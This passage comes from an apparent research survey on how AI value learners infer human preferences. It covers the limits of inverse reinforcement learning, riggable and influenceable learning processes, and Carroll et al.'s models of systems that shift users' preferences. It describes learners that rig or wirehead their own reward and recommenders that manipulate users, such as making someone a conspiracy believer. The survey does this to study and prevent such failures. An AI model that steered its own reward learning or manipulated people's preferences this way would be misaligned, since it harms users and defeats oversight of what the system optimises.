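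Gustafsson argues that even gaps in preferences are irrational, and constructs a longer series of offers in which someone with gaps has to pay. His argument needs extra assumptions, including that she should not reject an option just because she gave up something better earlier. He acknowledges that the argument would fail if she were required to stick to her plan unless she preferred to abandon it, but he sees no good reason for that requirement.

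Even if she never loses anything, an optimizer may still be able to influence whether she ends up in music or law, depending on what the value learner does when she has no preference. If it treats every "I can't say" as acceptance of the newer option, the optimizer can move her in either direction between two options she can't compare, and may be able to lead her to options well outside any cycle in her preferences. If the value learner keeps the current option unless she clearly prefers the new one, the optimizer can't use her missing preferences this way, but the result depends on which option came first.

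## What theorems say about inferring values from irrational behaviour

The theorems about agendas take a person's preferences as given. A value learner first has to find out what those preferences are, often by watching what the person does. Because people make mistakes, the learner has to decide which actions reflect what the person wants and which are errors. It cannot decide this from behaviour alone, and a wrong guess can badly distort its conclusions about the person's values.

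### The ordinary ambiguity

Even a person who never makes mistakes leaves inverse reinforcement learning with more than one answer. Doubling all her rewards doesn't change what she should do, and neither does moving a reward from one moment to another. Suppose she gives a reward one step away 0.9 times the weight of an immediate one. If a learner adds 9 points for entering a café and subtracts 10 for leaving it a step later, the changes cancel, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. In general, the learner can give each situation $s$ any number of points $\Phi(s)$ and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

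$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.9. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if the learner knows the discount factor and how the world responds to her actions, her behaviour determines her reward function up to a change of this kind. This ambiguity is mostly harmless. All the remaining reward functions rank her possible courses of action in the same order, so an AI system acting in the same surroundings can use any of them. The problem is harder if the learner also doesn't know her discount factor or her beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour cannot pin down rewards, discounting and beliefs together without further restrictions.

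The ambiguity also stops being harmless when someone's preferences change as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1 point. Exercising costs another 16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. The person gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+t)$, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better than a constant factor does. Before joining, she values the whole plan at

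$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and she goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that for people who discount in this way, IRL generally cannot learn enough to identify the best course of action, however much data it has. It isn't even clear what "best" means here, since someone has to decide whether her plan or her later wish to go home should count.

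### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

In all these cases the learner had a correct model of how the person's choices depended on her wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a complete pattern of behaviour. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and slips. A pair fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces exactly what the person does.

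The theorems also assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Asking questions doesn't help either, because the person's answers are also behaviour.

Consider a man who smokes every evening and throws the packet away every morning. Most people would say that he wants to quit and gives in to temptation, but several other pairs fit just as well:

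| Reward function | Planner | What an AI maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for smoking in the evening, 1 for throwing the packet away in the morning | Takes the action with the most points | Help him do both |
| Minus 1 point for each of these | Takes the action with the fewest points | Stop him doing either |
| 0 points for everything | Ignores the reward and does what he does | Anything at all |
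| Points for not smoking | Works well in the morning, gives in to temptation in the evening | Keep cigarettes out of the house |
| Points for smoking | Works well in the evening, gives in to guilt in the morning | Rescue the packet |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three rows degenerate pairs. In these pairs, he is a perfect maximiser, a perfect minimiser, or someone whose behaviour has nothing to do with his wants. Anyone can build all three for any person from a record of what that person does.

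The third row also contains the proof of their first theorem, that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that ignores its reward function would fit the man's behaviour equally well if his only goal were to collect umbrellas. A learner with no assumptions about planners therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

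An AI system that has to act despite this ignorance may do badly. Its regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved, judged by the person's true reward function, and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy $\pi$ the system follows,

$$\max_{R}\,\text{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\text{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

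For some reward function, the system's regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose the system must press one of two buttons, one worth 1 to the person and the other worth minus 1. The worst possible regret is 2, from pressing the wrong button. If the system tosses a coin, it scores 0 on average, for a regret of 1, and no other method has a better worst case.

The theorem shows that a bad result cannot be ruled out, but not that one is likely. NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, published three reviewers' comments on an earlier draft. One complained that the draft contained strong claims about people but no human data. Another thought that this part added little to Everitt's theorem and that the important new result was the one about simplicity.

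### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the result, describes a made-up rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations say it should go. The angel theory is less simple, but a physicist who believed it would make the same predictions as everyone else. A mistake about preferences, however, has practical consequences, because an AI system that maximises the wrong reward function will act differently from one that maximises the right one.

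Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, written $K$. Their argument has three steps. First, a program that describes a fitting pair needs only a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the person's behaviour. The behaviour is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. Second, a program for the behaviour needs only a few more lines to describe any of the degenerate pairs. For the first one, those lines would give a point to whatever action the person takes and then choose the action with the most points. So if $D$ is a degenerate pair and $(p,R)$ is any pair that fits,

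$$K(D) \leq K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest.

The third step is that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. It must specify how large each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. The behaviour alone doesn't contain this information, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and in Slovic and Tversky's experiment on Savage's axiom some changed their minds about it after reading one argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call this step a conjecture. If it is true, a learner that prefers simple explanations will favour the degenerate pairs over the right one.

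Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour, another fitting pair can be made by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and having the planner treat every reward as a penalty. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

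One reviewer pointed out that $c$ might be large. The number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length, so if $c$ were 100 bits, being "among the simplest" would mean little. The draft also relied on an unjustified assumption that the right pair is complex. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and found the explanation in the reply to the reviews convincing.

A more basic limitation is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes millions of lines. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their claim fails in such a language, and that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. But this is little help to a designer, who would need to know the right pair to build the language. The inequality also applies to the right pair,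 so in any language that can apply a planner to a reward function and insert a minus sign in a few lines, the right pair can be simpler than the degenerate ones by at most $c$.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes these three pairs but still allows mixtures of them, such as one pair for the man's evenings and another for his mornings.

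### Normative assumptions

The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about people's rewards or planners that it cannot get from observation alone. One example is that people who miss a deadline usually wanted to meet it. Another is that someone who smokes at night and regrets it in the morning is more likely to be mistaken at night than in the morning.

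*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes she plans well might infer that she likes losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it. If it instead assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards, it might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an AI system could then delete her draft so that she can write it again. Most likely, she underestimated how long the work would take, as people generally do.

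They also list more general assumptions that a designer could make, such as that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This excludes some strange planners, but it still allows a person who does as badly as possible by their own values in every task. A designer can exclude this case by also assuming that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, or by including some tasks where the person's goal is already known. For example, a chess player in a tournament is presumably trying to win, so her losing moves reveal something about how she makes mistakes.

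Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker and has a hand that only one very unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, is betting as if he has that hand, and Alice bets too. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning as a computer program could tell them apart by checking whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. That requires another assumption, that the labels in the program mean what they appear to mean, which would be much harder to check in a brain.

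People infer one another's values from irrational behaviour every day. Most people would agree about the student, and nobody thinks that she enjoys missing deadlines. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people too, so people whose judgements of one another agree must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity. An AI system could use the same assumptions, which makes the result less discouraging. But people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's judgements of their own values vary with the order of the questions. The shared assumptions probably settle easy cases such as the student's, but in harder cases, a learner that asks people what counts as a mistake will inherit the inconsistencies it was meant to resolve.

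### When the model of human error is slightly wrong

A second reply is that psychologists already know a lot about human biases, so a designer can choose a roughly correct planner. How much this helps depends on how strongly small errors in the planner affect the inferred reward function.

Most IRL methods use one of a few simple planners. One assumes that people always choose the best action. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is how good the action is for her and $\beta$ is how reliably she chooses the best one. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train chatbots.

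Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out which errors these planners can tolerate. The first planner tolerates none. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still identify the best actions as long as the person takes them more often than any others, even if the exact probabilities are wrong. To rank all her possible courses of action correctly, it can be wrong only about $\beta$. These results help to explain why random slips are the least worrying kind of inconsistency. A shopper who usually picks the right milk still takes the best action most often, but the smoker, if he really wants to quit, does not, because he makes the same mistake every evening.

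Neither planner gives any guarantee if the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor or about how the world responds to her actions. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that if the learner were nearly right about these, the inferred reward function would be nearly right too, but their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all courses of action identically, 0.5 that their rankings are roughly unrelated, and 1 that their rankings are opposite. Any error in the discount factor, however small, allows a distance of 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

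In the café example, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the person's is 0.89. It cannot distinguish her true reward function from one that adds 90 points for entering the café and subtracts 100 for leaving, because these changes cancel at 0.90. At 0.89, they leave a bonus of 90 − 89 = 1 point for going to the café, which may be enough to change which route looks best. Adding 9,000 and subtracting 10,000 would leave a bonus of 100 points. However small the error in the discount factor, large enough numbers would produce a bonus that changes which route looks best.

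A mistake about how the world works can even reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid where someone who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves, and another could give minus 1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 point for trying to go right, so if their rewards for the other directions match, they predict the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where people always move in the direction they intend, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

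These are worst-case results, so one counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee. A reward function with 90 points for entering a café and a penalty of 100 for leaving it looks contrived, and a learner that excluded such functions might do much better. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this but add that the designer must then make sure not to exclude the true reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also give a worst case. When actions can vary continuously, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice, and prove that under a further condition the expected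 error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The condition roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone more likely to choose vanilla. They show that it fails in a simple navigation problem.

Their experiments fit the more hopeful result. They simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the learner's model moved closer to how these people played, its estimate of the reward improved steadily, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward. However, the learner's task was easy, since it only had to infer the position of the landing pad. Human values involve far more unknowns, so errors can more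 easily go unnoticed.

*Human irrationality* (2021) also offers some support for relying on known biases. In simulations, learners that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality made very poor inferences. But in many cases, learners that modelled the correct type of bias, such as short-sightedness, did much better, even if they had its strength wrong.

A designer who doesn't know the type of bias might try to learn it from data. In 2019, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner and then used it to infer rewards. They tested two versions of this method on simulated people with several biases. One version was given the rewards for some tasks, and the other assumed that people are close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit, even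 when it was given some of the rewards. They concluded that for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine data with what they already know about human biases. Better networks may have reduced the errors since then, but they cannot remove the need for assumptions.

### A person who is still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how much a value learner can infer from someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer trying different genres. They consider two kinds of viewer.

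The first kind of person eventually stops losing out by her choices, meaning that her average regret falls to zero. The value learner can do nearly as well for her as she does for herself by copying her most recent choice. But it cannot learn anything reliable about the rest of her preferences. If she always watches thrillers, she may love them and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally, and her record is the same in both cases. If the cinema stops showing thrillers, the learner has no basis for choosing what to suggest instead.

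The second kind follows the Boltzmann rule and gradually forms accurate estimates of how much she enjoys each genre. She keeps making mistakes, but makes larger ones less often, so the value learner can use them to infer how much she likes each alternative. If she watches thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and westerns 10 percent, and $\beta$ is 1, the value learner can infer that she values thrillers $\ln(60/30) \approx 0.69$ more than comedies, and comedies $\ln(30/10) \approx 1.10$ more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error shrinks towards zero once she has tried every option, provided that her estimates improve fast enough. They conjecture a similar guarantee for how closely the inferred rewards reproduce the probabilities of her choices.

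Imperfect choices can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, but only if the imperfections follow a known rule. The proof also assumes that the viewer has a fixed reward function and learns it through experience. An optimizer that controls her experience could keep her from learning it, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did in the game with the two squares.

### How an optimizer could use the ambiguity

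These theorems show that the inferred values are underdetermined, but none of them includes an optimizer that could exploit this. Whether anyone could exploit it depends on who controls the learner's assumptions and data. Someone who could choose any planner could make the learner infer any reward function, because Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem guarantees that every reward function has a planner that fits the observed behaviour. This would require control over the learner's design, but no change in the person whose values are being inferred.

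By the theorem, behaviour underdetermines values even when a person's preferences are perfectly consistent, but inconsistency makes more planners believable. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, few people will believe a designer who claims that she secretly wants coffee. The smoker contradicts himself every day, so any sensible account of him has to treat some of his behaviour as a mistake. A cigarette company could fund research on excessive guilt, a nicotine patch company could fund research on temptation, and both could cite real behaviour. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of an AI system that might decide that someone's coffee drinking is a mistake, or that her mistake is not taking heroin, since she would behave as if she wanted it once she had tried it. Few people would accept the second conclusion, but her behaviour doesn't rule it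 out, so rejecting it requires a normative assumption.

An optimizer that cannot change the planner may still be able to choose which situations the learner observes. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is given the person's behaviour in every situation, so nobody can mislead it by selecting the evidence. Real learners see only a sample. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the man wants to smoke if it sees him only in the evening, and that he wants to quit if it sees him only in the morning. Hong and colleagues set aside their worst case because it requires the person's errors to coincide with the data, but this is less reassuring when someone selects the data, because they can look for situations where the person makes errors.

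In these cases, the optimizer can lead the learner to far fewer conclusions than the theorem allows. By choosing between mornings and evenings, it can get the learner to conclude that the man wants to smoke or that he wants to quit, but not that he wants to collect umbrellas. To produce other conclusions, it would have to change what he does, which is possible if the learner acts on him while still learning about him.

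## Formal models of learners that influence what they learn

A value learner that acts while it is still learning can affect its own evidence. If it also earns reward under whatever values it ends up with, it has a reason to steer its learning toward values that are easier to satisfy. The post *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that controls access to the private part of a forum. The bot earns reward for admitting authorized users, whom it identifies by asking for a password, so it can earn more by telling people the password first. Wireheading means securing reward by interfering with whatever produces the reward signal, and the post argues that value learners are particularly vulnerable to this form of it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces the problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. An agent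 that already wants something has a reason to stop its programmers from teaching it to want something else.

### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong and colleagues made the problem precise with their example of the child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and a history $h$ is the full record of what the learner did and observed. After each history, the learning process $\rho$ gives every candidate reward function $R$ a probability. The reward the learner can expect is

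$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, $R$ is fixed and the policy affects only what happens. Here the policy also affects which $R$ the learner will use to score what happens.

As before, banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, and a child that knows its mother would say banker and its father doctor can choose its reward by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable, because the reward function that the child should expect to end up with depends on its policy. A process is unriggable if, at every stage, the sum

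$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e_\rho(h),\qquad\text{where } e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy. Ordinary evidence has this property. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain may become more or less confident after reading the forecast, but she can't expect the forecast to raise her estimate on average.

Now suppose the parents agree with each other, but the child doesn't know whether they favour banking or medicine. Whichever parent it asks, it finds out something that was true beforehand. This process is uninfluenceable, which means that some rule $\eta$ connects each possible world $\mu$ to the right reward function, and the learner's actions only provide evidence about which world it is in:

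$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Between these two cases is a child who thinks that each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. It expects an equal chance of banking and medicine whomever it asks, so it cannot rig the result. But if the mother would in fact say banker and the father doctor, the child's choice of parent decides the career: banking is certainly right if it asks its mother, and medicine is certainly right if it asks its father. No rule could have assigned both answers to that world in advance, so the process is influenceable.

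| What the child believes about its parents | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each may say either career, independently | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
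| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

The child follows the same rule in all three rows. Only its beliefs about its parents differ, so a designer can't tell whether a process is riggable by looking at the rule alone.

### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that a learner can manipulate even an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the learner plays white or black, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that makes it earn the point if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it presses the switch, there is an even chance that the point will be for a white win rather than a black one, so the process is unriggable. But a learner that presses the switch only has to lose, which is much easier than winning against an opponent who is also trying to win.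 The definition of unriggable covers only how likely each reward function is, not whether the learner gets each one in circumstances where it is easy to satisfy.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible worlds, one can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable process that makes the same predictions about the world and has the same expected reward function after every history. A learner that maximises reward would behave the same way under both. However, the constructed process may be learning about very odd goals. In one such construction for the child with two independent parents, the correct reward function in the world where both parents say banker is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. In worlds where they disagree, it is an equal mixture of the banker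 and doctor rewards. No parent would recommend these goals, although they average out to what the parents say.

A riggable process can also lead a learner to choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. A banker would then get 9 after asking the mother and 10 after asking the father, and a doctor would get 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother because she will say banker, which gives it 9 points, while the father will say doctor, which gives it only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner that maximises its expected reward never makes such a choice if its process is unriggable. A riggable process does not necessarily lead to such a choice with its actual reward functions, but they prove that for any riggable process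 there is a relabelling of those functions with which it would.

### Using the answer that would have been given

The paper's repair is to base the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Imagine telling a learner to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. It can't change what is in the envelope. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour's time, the learner can write its own reward function. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the learner on, the learner can still write in it, but gains nothing by doing so. With $\pi_0$ for the default policy, the rule for each world becomes

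$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

This works for any learning process, and the result is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair in a simulated grid of twelve squares. The father is one square west of the starting point and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Before asking either parent, a learner gives each career a probability of one half. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual learner treats her answer as correct, and the researchers scored both learners against her answer.

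| What the learner believes | Standard learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | Asks the father, who is closer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
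| They agree, but the learner doesn't know on what | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner already knows what its mother would say, but it can use the banker reward only after hearing her say it. In the second, it knows that either parent would say doctor, so it avoids asking and expects to score 4.9 from the half of its reward function that still values money. In the third row, the unriggable case, the learner has no bias towards either career, but it asks whichever parent is more convenient and scores lower when that parent disagrees with the one whose answer counts.

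The comparison favours the counterfactual learner because the experiment treats the mother as right. If the father had been right, taking the money at once in the first row would have scored −0.1. The repair therefore moves the choice of parent from the learner to whoever writes the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" for a machine, and to work out a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

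The definitions also concern only the learner's own influence. If a bank's recruiter talks to the mother before the child asks her, the child may learn her answer by an uninfluenceable process, but the recruiter has still steered the result. A company could do the same by writing in the envelope before anyone turns the learner on. Uninfluenceability protects against a learner steering toward a particular answer, but other safeguards would be needed against influence from anyone else.

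*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, warns that a learning process can be open to manipulation even if it seems to treat a person's values as a fixed fact and update its beliefs about them from evidence. The designer still has to specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences. The child with two independent parents has a prior and updates it, but it has no rule for deciding which career is right when the parents disagree. An uninfluenceable process would need such a rule, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody can get it from behaviour alone.

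### An inconsistent person as two parents

For a learner, a person whose answers depend on how they are asked is like two parents who disagree, because the learner can choose which answer it gets. In Loomes and Pogrebna's data, stated values favoured the long shot far more often than choices between bets and cash did. A learner that knows this and can pick either method has a learning process that is riggable in the strict sense, because the result it should expect depends on what it does. If it earned more from people who liked long shots, it would ask for stated values.

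A person's inconsistency is useful to a reward-seeking learner mainly because it follows a pattern the learner can know in advance. A person who gives the same ranking by every method resembles two parents who agree, so the learner gains nothing by choosing the question. Unpredictable inconsistency would be closer to the case of the independent parents. The method would still affect what the learner concluded about particular people, but the learner could not use it to push the average in a favoured direction. With preference reversals it could, because their direction is predictable, as Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted it.

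The counterfactual repair applies here too. The designer could specify one wording, order and response method for the learner's questions, and have the learner pursue the values it would have inferred from answers given that way. The learner would then have no reason to prefer another question. But the designer would still have to decide whether to rely on people's stated values or their choices.

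### A person who changes

The learner can also influence its result by changing the person. Micah Carroll and colleagues model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for how actions lead from one situation to another, and a single reward function. Their dynamic-reward version is

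$$\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of situations and $A$ the set of actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a possible "cognitive state" of the person, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and $R_\theta$ is the reward function she has in that state. The transition rule $T$ gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together. The system's actions can therefore change how the person will judge its later actions.

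The main example is a man called Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a believer, and if it does nothing, he returns to his usual self.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Bob's usual self wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer. As a believer, he wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

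Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he would give them at each moment. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$, while showing him the theories every time earns

$$-100+100(H-1)$$

Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20 and showing them totals 0. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 30 and showing them totals 100. A system that looks at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a believer against his initial wishes, and he will be pleased about it afterwards.

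Adding up the ratings assumes that the points mean the same thing to both versions of Bob, and nothing in the model guarantees that they do. A defender of this objective might reply that if Bob objected so strongly, he should have given a penalty larger than 100 that grew with the number of steps. But Bob the believer could then raise his own ratings, and the two could continue indefinitely.

The same table describes Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After a nudge she has more energy and is glad of it, and she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Any objective that uses only the numbers in the table must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might approve of the nudge for Diana. If so, the reason for treating the two differently has to come from outside the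 model.

### Eight ways to count changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. Derek is a useful second test case. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but the system could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. The last two columns of the table assume that Bob is not yet a believer and Derek is not yet a poet.

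| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Shows Bob conspiracy theories? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes, over three or more steps | No |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the system | No | Yes |
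| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how his preferences develop | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with no weight on later steps | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | No | No |

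Real-time and final reward both give the system a reason to make the person easier to please. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Final reward allows more of this influence, since even over a single step the system does better by converting Bob, because only his rating after the conversion counts.

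Using the initial reward protects Bob only if the designer measured his preferences before he became a believer. Otherwise, the system would work to keep him one, and retraining it later might not help, since he would still say he wanted the material. Derek's case shows that the system can also move a person away from the preferences it serves. It satisfies his ambition by making him a poet, and he then rates every step at −10. The result is the same if the system instead uses the preferences Derek would have developed without it, because he would have remained ambitious. A therapy chatbot with this second objective would also have no reason to help a patient improve more than they would have without it.

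A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to influence people gradually, but it can still favour influence that raises reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned afterwards, which a myopic system ignores. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to make up for any reward it loses at first, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple setting with one irreversible change of preferences, a system that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average reward is higher afterwards. They also construct an example in which influence is optimal when the horizon is an odd number of steps but not when it is even, so no horizon is safe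 in general.

A designer who privileges one version of the person must already know which version has authority, the problem that extrapolation procedures are meant to solve. Pursuing that version's wishes can also turn the person into someone else, as with Derek.

The remaining two objectives are much more cautious. Constrained real-time reward requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfies this requirement is to do nothing. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence if every version of the person finds the policy at least as good as inaction:

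$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be replaced by another passing policy that is better for one version of the person without being worse for another version. Bob's usual self loses 110 points every time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, so the system never shows him one. For the same reason, it never nudges Diana. *Constructive Alignment* predicts that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real situations. It concludes that alignment stays underdetermined until someone makes assumptions about which of a person's changing preferences should count.

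Requiring unanimity can also permit influence that many people would object to. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for, so he aims for two and drinks one. The system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Each version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one and treats its own level of anxiety as given, so they all approve, and under ParetoUD the system frightens him. His rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5 because he now worries about water. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

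These examples are small and use numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how its actions affect them. This strengthens the result in one respect, because better measurement of people's preferences would not remove the disagreement between the two Bobs. Inaction is also hard to define, and its definition affects what counts as influence. A news recommender has to show something, and in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a population instead of a single user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment and with differences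 between people.

### How far ahead a user has to plan

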